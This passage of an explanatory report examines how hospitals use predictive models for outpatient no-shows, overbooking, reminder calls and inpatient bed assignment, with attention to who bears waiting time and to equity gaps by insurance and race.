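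Agovi and colleagues found broadly similar performance across most racial and ethnic groups, but their table shows some differences in calibration. The model underestimated Black patients' no-shows by 14%, even though version 1 included race as an input. A clinic that used this score to overbook would therefore double-book Black patients somewhat less often than it would with an accurate score. Black patients could still have higher scores than white patients on average, but the study doesn't report average scores by group. If the clinic used the score to decide whom to call with reminders, the same error would lead it to call fewer Black patients than an accurate score would, and Agovi and colleagues warn of missed outreach to some groups.

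The researchers found the score modestly useful for outreach if a clinic contacted everyone with a predicted risk above a cut-off between 20% and 30%. A score this weak may be good enough for outreach but not for double-booking, because an unnecessary phone call wastes a few minutes of staff time, while a misjudged double-booking can keep a patient waiting half an hour. The results come from a single health network and an old version of the model. When they used version 2's definition of a no-show, the ranking of patients improved, but calibration got worse and the benefit for outreach disappeared.

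### Deep Medical's software in the English NHS

UCSF kept the help for patients but not the overbooking. Deep Medical, a British company co-founded by the doctor Benyamin Deldar, sells both in one product. Its software predicts which patients are likely to miss an outpatient appointment and offers them a more convenient one, for example in the evening or at the weekend if they can't take time off during the day. It also makes "back-up bookings", so that another patient can use the doctor's time if the first doesn't come.

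The software's inputs include a patient's job, childcare and caring commitments, as well as traffic and weather, according to Digital Health's *Mid and South Essex deploys AI communications solution* (2024). Many of these reflect how much control patients have over their time. A job with fixed hours is a good reason to offer a patient an evening appointment, but a clinic could also use it to predict that the patient will miss an 11 a.m. appointment and book a second patient into the same slot.

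NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* announced the first trial in February 2023, at Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust, a group of hospitals serving 1.2 million people. In it, the health secretary, Steve Barclay, said the software could offer patients appointments they were more likely to attend "with 90% accuracy". He didn't define accuracy. The trust's patients missed about 8% of their appointments, so predicting that everyone would attend would be right about 92% of the time.

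In *NHS turns to AI to solve its "missed appointments" problem*, Waterfield reports that Sam Smith of medConfidential, a group that campaigns on medical privacy, wanted to see evidence that Deep Medical's software was "any more useful than astrology". Waterfield also describes an earlier model from University College Hospital in London, which identified 90% of the patients who missed MRI scans but wrongly flagged about half of those who came. If 80 of 1,000 patients missed their appointments, a model like that would flag 72 of them along with 460 patients who attended, so about 86% of the flagged patients would turn up. Deep Medical's model may be much better, but the company's public claims don't include an AUC or a false-alarm rate that would show whether it is.

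The pilot ran from March to September 2023, with urology, dermatology and pain management joining in phases. NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) reports that non-attendance fell by 30%, that the software prevented 377 missed visits and that the trust saw 1,910 additional patients. It gives no breakdown by deprivation or ethnicity and no figures for waiting times at the clinic.

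### Where the additional patients came from

The trust saw five additional patients for every no-show it prevented, so better attendance cannot account for most of them. Deldar accounts for this in the same release by saying that the software reduces missed appointments by 30% and "gets other patients into the remaining 70%".

That accounts for only part of the gap. If 377 visits are 30% of those that patients would otherwise have missed, they would have missed about 1,257 and still missed about 880. Even if back-up patients had filled all 880 slots, the trust would have gained 1,257 attended appointments in total, 653 short of 1,910. If the 1,910 excludes the 377, the shortfall is 1,030.

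Late cancellations are probably also part of the explanation. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical* presents the software as a way to refill slots that patients cancel at short notice, and gives national figures of 8 million missed appointments and 4 million short-notice cancellations. If the pilot clinics had the same ratio, patients would have cancelled about 630 slots late. Adding these to the 1,257 gives nearly 1,890, which is very close to the reported number.

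The match is almost too good, because the clinics would have had to recover practically every lost slot. To do that with back-up bookings, the software would have to predict almost exactly which patients would stay away. It seems more likely that some of the 1,910 were back-up patients who arrived when the original patient had come too. In those cases the trust did see an additional patient, but somebody waited, or the doctor hurried or finished late. Other possible explanations are more innocent. For example, the 30% may describe only some of the clinics, or the trust may have counted additional patients against an earlier period when it ran fewer sessions. NHS England did not publish the calculation or explain in either announcement what happens when both patients arrive.

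If the 377 are part of the 1,910, about 80% of the gain came from giving slots to other people and 20% from helping the original patients attend. Deldar (2025) later wrote that the only purpose of such technology should be to help providers reach the patients most at risk. The evening appointments fit that purpose well, but the back-up bookings do not.

### The rollout to other trusts

NHS England had planned tests at five more trusts in 2023. In March 2024 it announced that ten more, which it did not name, would get the software "in the coming months". Mid and South Essex extended the system to the whole trust on 30 July 2024.

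For that extension, Clinical Services Journal's *AI partnership targeting non-attendance forecasted to save trust £28m annually* gives a forecast of 100,000 to 150,000 extra patients a year. At the pilot's rate, the three specialties would see about 3,800 a year, so the forecast is at least 26 times as many. Some of that increase is plausible, since a whole trust has many more clinics. The often-quoted saving of £27.5 million a year is also a forecast, although South Warwickshire University NHS Foundation Trust has described it as money the software "is now helping to save".

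South Warwickshire and the neighbouring George Eliot Hospital began using Deep Medical's score in 2024 to help volunteers decide which patients to phone before their appointments. The trusts report 28.8% fewer missed appointments than before the calls began. Mark Lever, who runs the volunteering charity Helpforce, said that the calls had already reduced missed appointments and that he expected the software to reduce them further. The 28.8% drop therefore appears to reflect the calls rather than the software's predictions.

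The clearest later record of Deep Medical, the back-up system's maker, is West Hertfordshire Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *DNA AI Prediction and Clinic Utilisation Systems (AI)* (2026), which lists a four-month pilot worth £25,000 before tax that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The company's usual price was £100,000 a year for each licence, according to *Outpatient flow tool*, its entry in a government catalogue. It is not clear whether West Hertfordshire or the Warwickshire trusts were among the ten, and no results for the ten as a group seem to have appeared by late 2026. No published figures break down patients' waiting times under the system by deprivation or ethnicity.

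People close to the project recognized part of this problem early. Q Exchange's *Missed Appointments* (2024) is a proposal for a study by National Voices, a coalition of health charities, with Deep Medical and the Essex trust as partners. It notes that the NHS had judged measures against missed appointments only by whether the number fell. The researchers wanted to interview 25 patients from disadvantaged groups about their experience of the new appointments, including any negative effects, and planned to publish a report in January 2025. The report does not seem to have appeared. In any case, interviews with patients who had been offered convenient slots might have left out the people who waited because of a back-up booking.

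According to the same proposal, patients in the most deprived areas miss 48% more appointments. They are the obvious people to help, but also the people for whose slots a clinic using a good predictor will most often book a back-up. Yet the absolute difference is small. If patients elsewhere miss 6% of their appointments, those in the most deprived areas miss about 9% and attend the other 91%.

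## Using the same predictions to help patients attend

A clinic that uses no-show scores to fill gaps by overbooking can also use them to prevent missed visits. It can phone the patients least likely to attend, arrange rides for them or offer them appointments by phone or video.

Patients with high no-show scores benefit when the clinic uses the scores to offer help instead of to overbook. Predictive overbooking puts patient D from the earlier five-patient example in a shared slot. If the clinic phones D instead and learns that the bus is unreliable, it can send a car. The model's mistakes then mainly hurt patients whose scores are too low, because nobody calls them.

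Researchers have built far more models to predict no-shows than they have tested ways of using them. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites a review of 52 publications since 2010, few of which evaluated any way of helping the patients their models identified. In Flagel's view, health systems have used these predictions at scale mainly to manage capacity.

### The MetroHealth trial

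In *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders*, Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues (2023) tested reminder calls at MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, Ohio, between January and September 2022. They randomly chose which adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of 15% or more would get a call from a scheduler in addition to the usual automated reminders. If a patient mentioned an obstacle, the scheduler could offer transport or a telehealth visit. The model, an Epic product trained on MetroHealth's own patients, did not use race and had an AUC of 0.80.

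Flagel reports that 33% of the 2,858 patients assigned to receive calls missed their appointments, compared with 36% of the 2,982 in the other group. With samples of this size, the true reduction is probably between 1 and 5 percentage points. Among Black patients, 36% of those assigned to receive calls missed their appointments, compared with 42% in the other group.

The publicity gave much larger numbers. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports a "36% reduction in no-show rates" among Black patients who received calls. A fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of 6 percentage points, or 14%. The university may have mistaken the called group's 36% no-show rate for the size of the reduction. Ideastream Public Media's *Want to help people make their doctor's appointments?* (2023) repeats a MetroHealth statement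 that patients were nearly 40% more likely to show up. By the trial's figures, the increase was about 5% for all patients and about 10% for Black patients.

Tarabichi and colleagues set out to learn whether such calls were equitable as well as effective, and before using the model they checked its calibration separately for Black and white patients. Their comparison by race is therefore more credible than one picked from many after the trial, although they may not have planned this exact analysis in advance.

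The reduction among Black patients is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is less certain that the calls helped them more than other patients. If half the patients were Black, for example, the rounded figures would imply that the calls made no difference to other patients and that the gap in no-show rates between Black and other patients fell from 12 percentage points to 6. But the margin of error on that 6-point change would be about 5 points either way, so the gap might have narrowed by only about 1 point.

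Tarabichi's explanation for a larger effect was that minority patients in Cleveland have less reliable internet access and use online patient portals less, so automated reminders reach fewer of them, and that they were more likely to answer the phone. The clinic kept making the calls after the trial.

### Results elsewhere

A trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, published in 2016, found a larger effect. It covered 2,247 primary care patients whose predicted risk of a no-show was at least 15%. Trained coordinators phoned half of them a week ahead and used techniques from behavioural research to help them plan for the visit. According to Flagel, the no-show rate was 22.8% in the group that was called and 29.2% in the other.

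*Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed that trial and seven other studies. Three of the eight tested phone calls, which cut no-shows by a median of 39%, but in two of these trials the comparison group got no reminder. Massachusetts General and MetroHealth tested adding a call to automated reminders, which is closer to the choice most clinics face now.

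Penn Medicine in Philadelphia tried the cheapest version, in which a computer makes the calls. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 59,994 patients over four weeks in 2024. Everyone got text messages, and half also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The no-show rate was 9.6% with the call and 11.3% without it. According to Penn Medicine's registration of the trial, patients qualified if Epic's model put their risk of a no-show at 15% or more, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk for these patients.

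*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) found no effect from phoning patients at high risk of missing MRI scans at the University Hospital of Zurich. A scheduling coordinator made the calls before the scans between March and December 2023. Of the 274 patients assigned to a call, 21.9% missed the scan, compared with 22.0% of the 460 who were not.

| Trial | No-shows without the call | No-shows with the call | Patients assigned to a call for each no-show avoided |
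|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, staff calls | 29.2% | 22.8% | 16 |
| MetroHealth, staff calls | 36% | 33% | 33 |
| MetroHealth, Black patients only | 42% | 36% | 17 |
| Penn Medicine, automated calls | 11.3% | 9.6% | 59 |
| Zurich, staff calls | 22.0% | 21.9% | no measurable effect |

The Zurich result is weaker evidence against calls than it looks. McMahon and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect one fewer no-show a week, which at about ten calls a week is a drop of ten percentage points, or nearly half of the group's no-shows. The margin of error on the actual difference is about 6 points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as MetroHealth's. The comparison was also not fully random, because on days when nobody made calls, every high-risk patient went into the comparison group.

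The calls were also basic. The coordinator had no script, didn't try again if nobody answered, and reached only 58% of the patients. The model was weak too, with an AUC of 0.61 in a live test before the trial. Its strongest predictor was an appointment with no recorded reason, but such appointments had become much rarer since the years its training data covered.

Studies without a comparison group, such as UCSF Health's, are harder to interpret, although UCSF's average fall of 9% is close to MetroHealth's relative reduction of 8%. Flagel also cites a primary care network in the United Arab Emirates where no-shows fell by 50.7% after staff began contacting high-risk patients, a far larger reduction than in any randomized trial in the table. That study had no comparison group either, and four of its eight authors were affiliated with the vendor.

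### Why answering the phone is not a fair test

In Zurich, McMahon and colleagues found that patients who answered the call missed 18.4% of their scans, while those who did not answer missed 26.7%. The difference is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that answering the call made patients more likely to attend.

But the patients who answered were not a random group. People who pick up an unknown number on a weekday may have more control over their time, a working phone or a more settled week, and any of these could also help them get to a scan. The comparison group must also have included people who would have answered and people who would not, but nobody could tell which were which because they were never called.

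The numbers fit this explanation well. They are almost exactly what we would expect if the call had no effect. If 58% of the comparison group would have answered a call, and those patients missed 18.4% of their scans while the rest missed 26.7%, the group as a whole would have missed 21.9%. The observed figure was 22.0%.

*No-Show Rates When Phone Appointment Reminders Are Not Directly Delivered* reports an even wider gap among 250 primary care patients with depression. Only 3% missed the visit after a live reminder, compared with 24% after a message and 39% when nobody answered. The same objection applies. A fair test compares everyone assigned to a call, whether or not they answered, with everyone not assigned to one, as the MetroHealth and Penn trials did.

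### Whether outreach needs a prediction

These trials show how calls affect high-risk patients, but not that a clinic needs a model to choose whom to call. Neither Flagel nor Oikonomidi and colleagues found a study that directly compared targeted with untargeted reminders.

Some indirect evidence supports targeting. *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders* reports a trial in which 54,066 patients got an automated reminder three days before the visit, one day before, or both. The second reminder cut no-shows by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points overall, but by 3.7 to 4.5 points among high-risk patients. A second reminder sent to a high-risk patient thus prevented roughly three to four times as many no-shows as one sent to the average patient. Patients were no less satisfied with their visits, so the second reminder did not seem to annoy them in this trial.

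This advantage matters little for automated messages, since the clinic can send them to everyone. Changing the wording may do more. Flagel cites a trial across 14 hospitals in Israel that tested eight new versions of a text message on all patients, without predicting who would miss an appointment. With the best version, 14.2% of patients missed their appointments, compared with 21.1% with the standard text. That is a larger reduction than any in the table above.

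Targeting matters more when staff have to phone patients themselves. UHP, a community health centre, has 3,000 appointments a day and cannot phone everyone, according to Healthcare IT News' *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months*. Tarabichi said another reason for using a model at MetroHealth was the fear that outreach without one would go to patients who had little trouble getting care, and so widen the gap.

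### Which patients the help reaches

Oikonomidi and colleagues found little evidence on equity. Only half the trials reported patients' race or ethnicity, and none of the three trials of phone calls reported whether the effect differed between groups. A trial of text messages for 158,669 appointments found no sign that the effect varied by age, sex, race or the fee patients had to pay.

The review's most worrying result comes from a trial of patient navigators, trained staff who help patients with obstacles to care. At an American cancer clinic, a navigator phoned the fifth of patients at highest risk, and no-shows fell by 45%. The effect was statistically significant for white and Black patients, English speakers and people with commercial insurance or Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. It was not significant for Hispanic or Asian patients, speakers of other languages,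 patients on Medicaid or those paying for themselves, even though the navigator spoke Spanish. Some of these groups may have been too small to show an effect, but the most intensive help may also have done least for some of the people with the most obstacles.

At Penn, Kavanaugh and colleagues found that the automated calls increased completed appointments most among Black patients, narrowing an existing gap. Together with MetroHealth's result, this makes it more plausible that calls can help Black patients at least as much as others.

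There is less evidence for rides and telehealth. In *Nudging New York*, Ruggeri, Folke and colleagues (2020) cite a Philadelphia study in which offering free transport to low-income patients had no effect on no-shows. They suggest the offer might have worked if the clinic had made it only to patients who said that transport was a problem, as MetroHealth's schedulers did. The MetroHealth trial can't show how much the rides contributed, because schedulers offered them along with the call.

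In *Racial, Ethnic, and Socioeconomic Differences in Primary Care No-Show Risk with Telemedicine*, Shah, Sharer and colleagues (2023) found that patients were less likely to miss a telehealth visit than an office visit. But patients who choose or are offered telehealth may differ from other patients. In *Telemedicine Reduces Missed Appointments but Disparities Persist*, Ojinnaka, Johnstun and colleagues (2024) also found fewer missed visits with telemedicine, but disparities remained. Mace reports that Black patients and patients who didn't speak English used telehealth less than others at UCSF, so a clinic that relies on it could miss some of the people it means to help.

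### What outreach and overbooking cost

At MetroHealth's overall rate, schedulers have to try to reach 33 patients to prevent one no-show. If each patient takes five minutes, including unanswered calls, that is about two and three-quarter hours of work, which costs the clinic $55 at an assumed $20 an hour. Ruggeri and colleagues estimated that a missed appointment cost a New York network of community clinics $89 in lost revenue, so the calls could just about cover their cost.

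That assumes every prevented no-show becomes a visit, but some patients cancel or reschedule instead. At Massachusetts General, attendance rose only from 51.9% to 54.3% of appointments, which could be chance. Oikonomidi and colleagues concluded that calls probably don't increase attendance, but Penn's much larger trial found an increase in completed appointments, from 75.9% to 77.8%.

Overbooking looks cheaper to the clinic because the clinic pays for overtime, while patients' waiting time isn't in any budget. In the earlier example, the cheapest order for five patients produced 17.3 minutes of waiting and 6.5 minutes of overtime, whereas four patients in four slots would have produced neither. The additional patient comes 60% of the time, so each extra visit adds about 11 minutes of overtime and 29 minutes of waiting, and the waiting falls on the patients with high scores.

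Even if the clinic counted a patient's minute as equal to a scheduler's, overbooking would still take less time in this example, because 40 minutes of patients' waiting is much less than two and three-quarter hours of staff calls. The case for calling therefore depends on who waits and who gets the care. Calls help the patient who would have missed the visit to attend, whereas overbooking gives the visit to someone else. Flagel cites research linking repeated missed primary care appointments to a risk of death up to three times as high, after adjustment for patients' existing illnesses. Missed visits may be partly a sign of other troubles, but these are clearly patients a clinic would want to see.

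Automated calls weaken the financial argument for overbooking. Penn's system had to call 59 patients for each no-show avoided, nearly twice as many as MetroHealth, but staff didn't have to make the calls. Kavanaugh and colleagues describe the calls as low-cost, and Penn adopted them across its health system after the trial.

### The slots that stay empty

The main objection to relying on outreach is that it leaves most gaps in the schedule unfilled, and the trials support this. Even among MetroHealth's high-risk patients assigned to calls, a third missed their appointments. Calling only high-risk patients also doesn't reduce absences among everyone else. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, 2026) found that the riskiest 20% of visits at a joint-replacement clinic accounted for about 60% of the no-shows. If calls cut no-shows among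 those visits by 15% to 22%, as at Penn and Massachusetts General, the clinic's total would fall by only 9% to 13%.

A clinic can offer some of the remaining gaps to patients on a waiting list if it learns of them in time. Calling a patient who can't come still helps, because if they cancel a few days ahead, the clinic can offer the slot to someone else. UCSF does this with Fast Pass, an Epic tool that messages patients who have asked for an earlier date. Ganeshan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* that patients accepted about 30% of the 21,978 slots offered over nine months. Those who completed their visits were seen a median of 14 days sooner.

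Nobody has to share a slot under Fast Pass, but its benefits are uneven. Patients whose main language was Chinese had 38% lower odds of accepting an offer than English speakers, and those who spoke languages other than English, Spanish or Chinese had 29% lower odds. Patients had to accept through an online portal within 12 hours, so a clinic could presumably reach more of them by phone. The 12-hour window also means Fast Pass can't fill the slot of someone who misses an appointment without cancelling.

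A clinic could ask patients to volunteer for those slots. One trial in Oikonomidi and colleagues' review offered endoscopy patients a "fast track" place within two weeks, when the usual wait was more than 30 days. Volunteers were given a morning or afternoon rather than a fixed time, and accepted that they might wait a long time or have to come back another day if too many booked patients arrived. The clinic ran about half an hour longer on those days, which also burdened staff.

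Black patients were about twice as likely as white patients to take a fast-track place, so they may again have done more of the waiting. This time, though, they had agreed to it and were examined weeks earlier in return. But a patient who is worried about a symptom and would otherwise wait more than a month may not feel free to refuse.

A clinic could also change how it books appointments. Ruggeri and colleagues found that sending automated reminders to all patients made little difference at 11 community clinics in New York, where the no-show rate was 41.6% before the reminders and 42.1% after. The strongest predictor of attendance was whether patients were seeing their regular clinician, followed by how soon the appointment was. These associations may not be causal, since patients with a regular clinician may be more settled in other ways. But earlier appointments with a familiar clinician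 would be worth having even if they didn't improve attendance.

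## Ward beds and help with discharge

Hospitals can't double-book beds the way clinics can double-book appointments, so when the wards are full, newly admitted patients wait in the emergency department, sometimes for more than a day. This is called boarding. *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors* (Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking boarding to medical errors, longer hospital stays and higher death rates.

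Many hospitals use fixed rules or software to decide which of these patients gets the next free bed. A hospital can also use predictions to choose which inpatients get help going home, since every discharge frees a bed.

### How hospitals match patients to beds

*Data-Driven Inpatient Bed Assignment* (Han, He and Oh, 2021) describes how a public hospital in Singapore assigns beds. A bed management unit receives each request and looks for a bed that matches the patient's specialty, sex and room class. If there is one, the patient gets it immediately, and if not, the patient usually waits. After a long wait, or when no matching bed is likely to come free within hours, staff may *overflow* the patient, which means sending them to another kind of bed, such as one in a general medical ward for a heart patient.

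Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, where Prucnal and colleagues did their study, uses an algorithm based on the time since each request and the type of bed available. The bed must offer the right level of care and belong to the right service, such as medicine or surgery. Patients who share a room must be of the same sex and have compatible infection precautions. Some patients need a single room, or one with special air pressure. Trained admitting staff oversee the process.

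Because of these constraints, the patient who has waited longest doesn't always get the next bed. A woman with a contagious infection may wait ten hours for a single room while a man who arrived much later takes a free bed in a men's room. The rule has a good medical reason and applies to everyone, but it makes some people wait longer. In Boston, patients who needed isolation boarded almost two hours longer than others, other things being equal.

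Matching can also depend on money. The Singapore hospital has rooms with one, four, six or eight beds, and demand is much higher for the six- and eight-bed rooms, which are subsidized. A patient who asked for a subsidized bed may therefore have to wait while a bed in a smaller room is empty, unless staff assign the patient to it.

Overflowing shortens the wait, but nurses on the other ward may know less about the patient's condition, and doctors lose time walking between wards. The patient also takes a bed that someone else may soon need. Han and colleagues cite another public hospital in Singapore where nearly 30% of patients admitted from the emergency department went to non-matching beds between 2008 and 2010.

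### What a bed-assignment model leaves out

Kilinc, Saghafian and Traub (2018), in *Dynamic Assignment of Patients to Primary and Secondary Inpatient Units*, modelled the choice between waiting and overflowing at Mayo Clinic Arizona, where patients boarded for an average of 111 minutes. The model sorts patients into classes by the ward that suits them best and looks for the policy with the lowest cost:

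cost = Σ (harm per hour of boarding × average number of patients boarding) + Σ (overflow penalty × overflows per hour)

The first sum is over patient classes, and the second is over every pairing of a class with a ward other than its own. The harm per hour is the rate of adverse events, such as hospital-acquired infections, multiplied by the cost of each event. The penalty represents the poorer care a patient may get on the wrong ward.

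For a simplified hospital with two wards, Kilinc and colleagues proved that it can be best to keep a bed empty while patients who belong on the other ward are boarding. When only a few are waiting, moving one may not be worth the penalty and the risk that one of the ward's own patients will soon need the bed. Once the queue is long enough, the ward should take one. In a simulation using the clinic's data, a simpler version of this policy cut average boarding time by 10 minutes, or 9%, and improved a combined measure of safety and quality by 14%.

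The formula does not include people still in the waiting room, some of whom go home before a doctor sees them, as Kilinc and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Boarding patients take up the space and staff that those people are waiting for. Keeping patients in the emergency department until the right ward has room may therefore lengthen the queue without adding to the model's cost. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Black patients wait longer than white patients to see an emergency doctor. Where that is true, Black patients would bear more of the wait that the formula ignores.

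Like the schedule cost, the formula adds up waiting time regardless of who waits, so the total would be the same even if patients on Medicaid always had the longest waits in their class. The model also treats every hour of boarding as equally dangerous, partly because Kilinc and colleagues had too little data to estimate how the risk changes over time.

When patients would do equally well on either ward, the policy that minimizes total harm gives priority to the class with the highest harm per hour divided by average length of stay. If two classes face the same harm per hour, but one stays four days on average and the other five, the four-day class always goes first because its patients free the bed sooner.

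The classes in this model are medical, and Kilinc and colleagues don't suggest ranking individuals by predicted length of stay. A hospital that did so could penalize Black patients. *Racial disparities in length of stay among severely ill patients* reports that Black patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, stayed 1.26 days longer than white patients who were similarly ill on arrival. If the predictions reflected that difference, Black patients would also wait longer for a bed.

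Han and colleagues' software instead maximizes the probability that *all* boarding patients get beds by their individual target times, subject to a limit on overflows. Suppose one plan gives two patients a 90% and a 10% chance of meeting their targets, and another gives each of them 50%. On average, one patient meets the target under either plan. But the chance that both do is 9% under the first plan and 25% under the second, so the software picks the second. This protects whoever has the worst chance without using any personal characteristics, although it still doesn't account for patients in the waiting room.

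Most emergency departments request a ward bed only after doctors have decided what to do with the patient. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) considers requesting beds earlier, based on expected admissions. Its proposed penalty rises with the number of patients boarding and the number of prepared beds left empty, and it may include a term for sudden surges in requests. Again, the penalty does not depend on which patients are boarding.

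At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, another Boston hospital, Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients had 26% lower odds of admission than white patients with similar recorded conditions. A model trained on such records to predict admissions could predict fewer among Black patients. If a hospital used those predictions to reserve beds early for individual patients, Black patients who needed admission could get their beds later.

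### Boarding times at Massachusetts General

Prucnal and colleagues expected a standardized process to reduce inequality in boarding. They analysed 22,291 admissions to general medical wards at Massachusetts General and left out intensive care, where rationing raises separate questions. Patients boarded for an average of 21 hours, and 35% boarded for more than a day.

The study period is unclear because the abstract gives February 2020 to February 2023, while the methods section gives January 2022 to December 2023. The number of admissions is plausible for either, at about 20 a day over the longer period or 31 a day over the shorter one. The discrepancy matters because only the abstract's dates include the first waves of COVID-19, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for the pandemic.

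The table compares patients who were similar in urgency, time and day of request, and special needs such as heart monitoring.

| Patients | Compared with | Difference in boarding (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid | Commercially insured | +85 | 49 to 121 |
| On Medicare | Commercially insured | +67 | 32 to 103 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | White, non-Hispanic | +14 | −22 to 51 |
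| Hispanic | White, non-Hispanic | −7 | −43 to 30 |
| Main language not English | Main language English | +15 | −17 to 47 |
| Without permanent housing | With permanent housing | +25 | −27 to 76 |
| Bed requested on a Sunday | Bed requested on a Monday | +248 | 202 to 294 |

Medicaid patients waited 85 minutes longer, which adds about 7% to the average wait. Crowding has a larger effect. Each additional patient boarding in the department added 25 minutes, so the extra wait for Medicaid patients was about the same as the wait added by three or four more people boarding.

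The differences by race and language were not statistically significant, but the results don't rule out that Black patients waited up to 51 minutes longer than white patients. (The abstract prints the interval as "22-51", without the minus sign before 22, which makes the difference look significant.) The study also compared Black and white patients with the same type of insurance, so its estimate excludes any difference in waits due to insurance. For example, if 45% of Black patients and 25% of white patients were on Medicaid and the rest had commercial insurance, the longer wait for Medicaid patients would by itself make Black patients wait 17 minutes longer on average.

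Staff can still influence the order in which patients get beds in two ways. A senior emergency nurse can give a patient extra priority for a clinical reason, such as dementia, which makes a long stay in a noisy department risky. The clinician who signs the admission order also chooses between a team based on one ward and a team whose patients are spread around the hospital. Beds with the second kind of team are meant for less complex patients and come free sooner. The analysis doesn't adjust for either choice. A next step would be to check whether Medicaid patients get extra priority or the beds that come free sooner less often than similar patients with commercial insurance.

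Part of the gap may also arise after the algorithm has run. Prucnal and colleagues measured the time from the bed request until the patient left the emergency department. That includes the time after a bed is ready, when a clinician and a nurse must each brief the ward team before a coordinator arranges transport. At Mayo Clinic Arizona, Kilinc and colleagues found that patients waited longer, on average, after being given a bed than before. If the same is true in Boston, Medicaid patients may be getting beds as promptly as everyone else and then waiting longer to move.

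Prucnal and colleagues suggest that Medicare patients board longer because older patients need more tests, and staff often wait for the results before moving them. Doctors may also realize sooner that an older patient needs to stay and request a bed earlier, which starts the measured boarding time earlier. In that case, some of the 67 minutes would not be extra time in the emergency department.

They are less sure about Medicaid. Patients on Medicaid may have more complicated illnesses, which the study could not check because it did not adjust for diagnosis or other health conditions. Or the hospital may admit more of them for less serious problems because they have poor access to regular care, and staff discretion may then affect their place in the queue. The second explanation fits the data less well. Patients in the middle triage category boarded 131 minutes less than those in the second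 most urgent one, and less complex patients are eligible for the beds that come free sooner.

The study can't show what the algorithm changed because it has no comparison hospital or earlier period. The algorithm may have removed a racial gap, or the hospital may never have had one. The algorithm may also have narrowed the gap between Medicaid and commercially insured patients, or had no effect on it. Prucnal and colleagues suggest that the standardized process may explain why they found no significant racial difference when earlier studies elsewhere had found longer waits for Black patients.

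Coggan and colleagues' results from Beth Israel Deaconess are a weak test of this. Between 2011 and 2019, Black patients there were more likely than white patients to spend over six and a half hours in the emergency department before admission, but that measure covers the whole emergency visit, including the wait for a doctor. The analysis also excluded anyone who stayed more than 24 hours, and over a third of the Massachusetts General patients boarded for longer than that. A better test would compare the gaps before and after a hospital introduced such an algorithm.

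### Who ends up in a hallway bed

Staff make some bed decisions without an algorithm. When an emergency department runs out of rooms, for example, they treat some patients in hallway beds. *Social Determinants of Hallway Bed Use* (Kim, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) points out that hospitals may have no objective policy for choosing these patients. Hallway patients have little privacy and may not want to talk about abuse or drug use where others can hear. In a survey the paper cites, emergency doctors reported that hallway care had led to delayed and mistaken diagnoses.

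The study began with 332,919 visits to two US teaching hospitals between 2013 and 2016. Staff put patients in hallway beds in 16% of visits and rarely moved them to a room later. Patients on Medicaid had 22% higher odds of a hallway bed than privately insured patients, after adjustment for age, sex, race, urgency, main complaint, earlier visits and how busy the department was. If 16% of privately insured patients were treated in the hallway, about 19% of otherwise similar Medicaid patients would be.

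Staff usually don't know a patient's insurance when they assign the bed. Kim and colleagues therefore treat Medicaid as a marker of poverty and suspect that staff respond to something visible that is associated with it. Their data can't show whether staff are influenced by prejudice or by a medical detail missing from the records.

Before adjustment, the gap was larger, partly because Medicaid patients came more often and more of them had psychiatric problems or were drunk. Drunk patients were especially likely to get a hallway bed, and each earlier visit raised the odds of getting one by 3%, which compounds to 34% after ten visits. A standardized rule based on complaint and visit history would reproduce this part of the gap. Staff discretion could explain at most the remaining 22%.

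Before adjustment, Black patients were also more likely to be in the hallway, by about 21% among patients of middling urgency. After adjustment, their odds were practically the same as those of white patients. As at Massachusetts General, Medicaid patients at the two hospitals were at a disadvantage, and there was no clear difference by race after adjustment for insurance and other factors. The comparison is loose because getting a room in the emergency department is different from getting a ward bed, but it suggests that a hospital could have no measurable racial gap of this kind without a standardized algorithm.

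Kim and colleagues propose asking staff to give a brief reason whenever they use a hallway bed, or showing each triage worker how often they put Medicaid patients in the hallway compared with their coworkers. They add that the simplest remedy is to move patients through the hospital faster, so that it needs fewer hallway beds.

### The Chicago length-of-stay model

The University of Chicago Medicine tried to use predictions to discharge patients sooner. Its data scientists built a model to find the inpatients most likely to leave early. The hospital would then assign those patients case managers to deal with anything that might delay their discharge.

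In UChicago Medicine's December 2018 interview *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a doctor at the university who studies health inequalities, describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. Data scientists began with clinical data and found that adding patients' postcodes made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed extra help with discharge to patients who were more often white, educated and well-off.

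Chin says the data scientists were "horrified" when they saw this and went to the hospital's director of diversity and inclusion, James Williams, and its Diversity and Equity Committee. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote, instead describes the two groups as identifying the problem together. In both accounts, people inside the hospital caught it before any patient lost out. Someone had to ask who would get the case managers, because the postcode improved accuracy and a test of accuracy would not have caught the problem.

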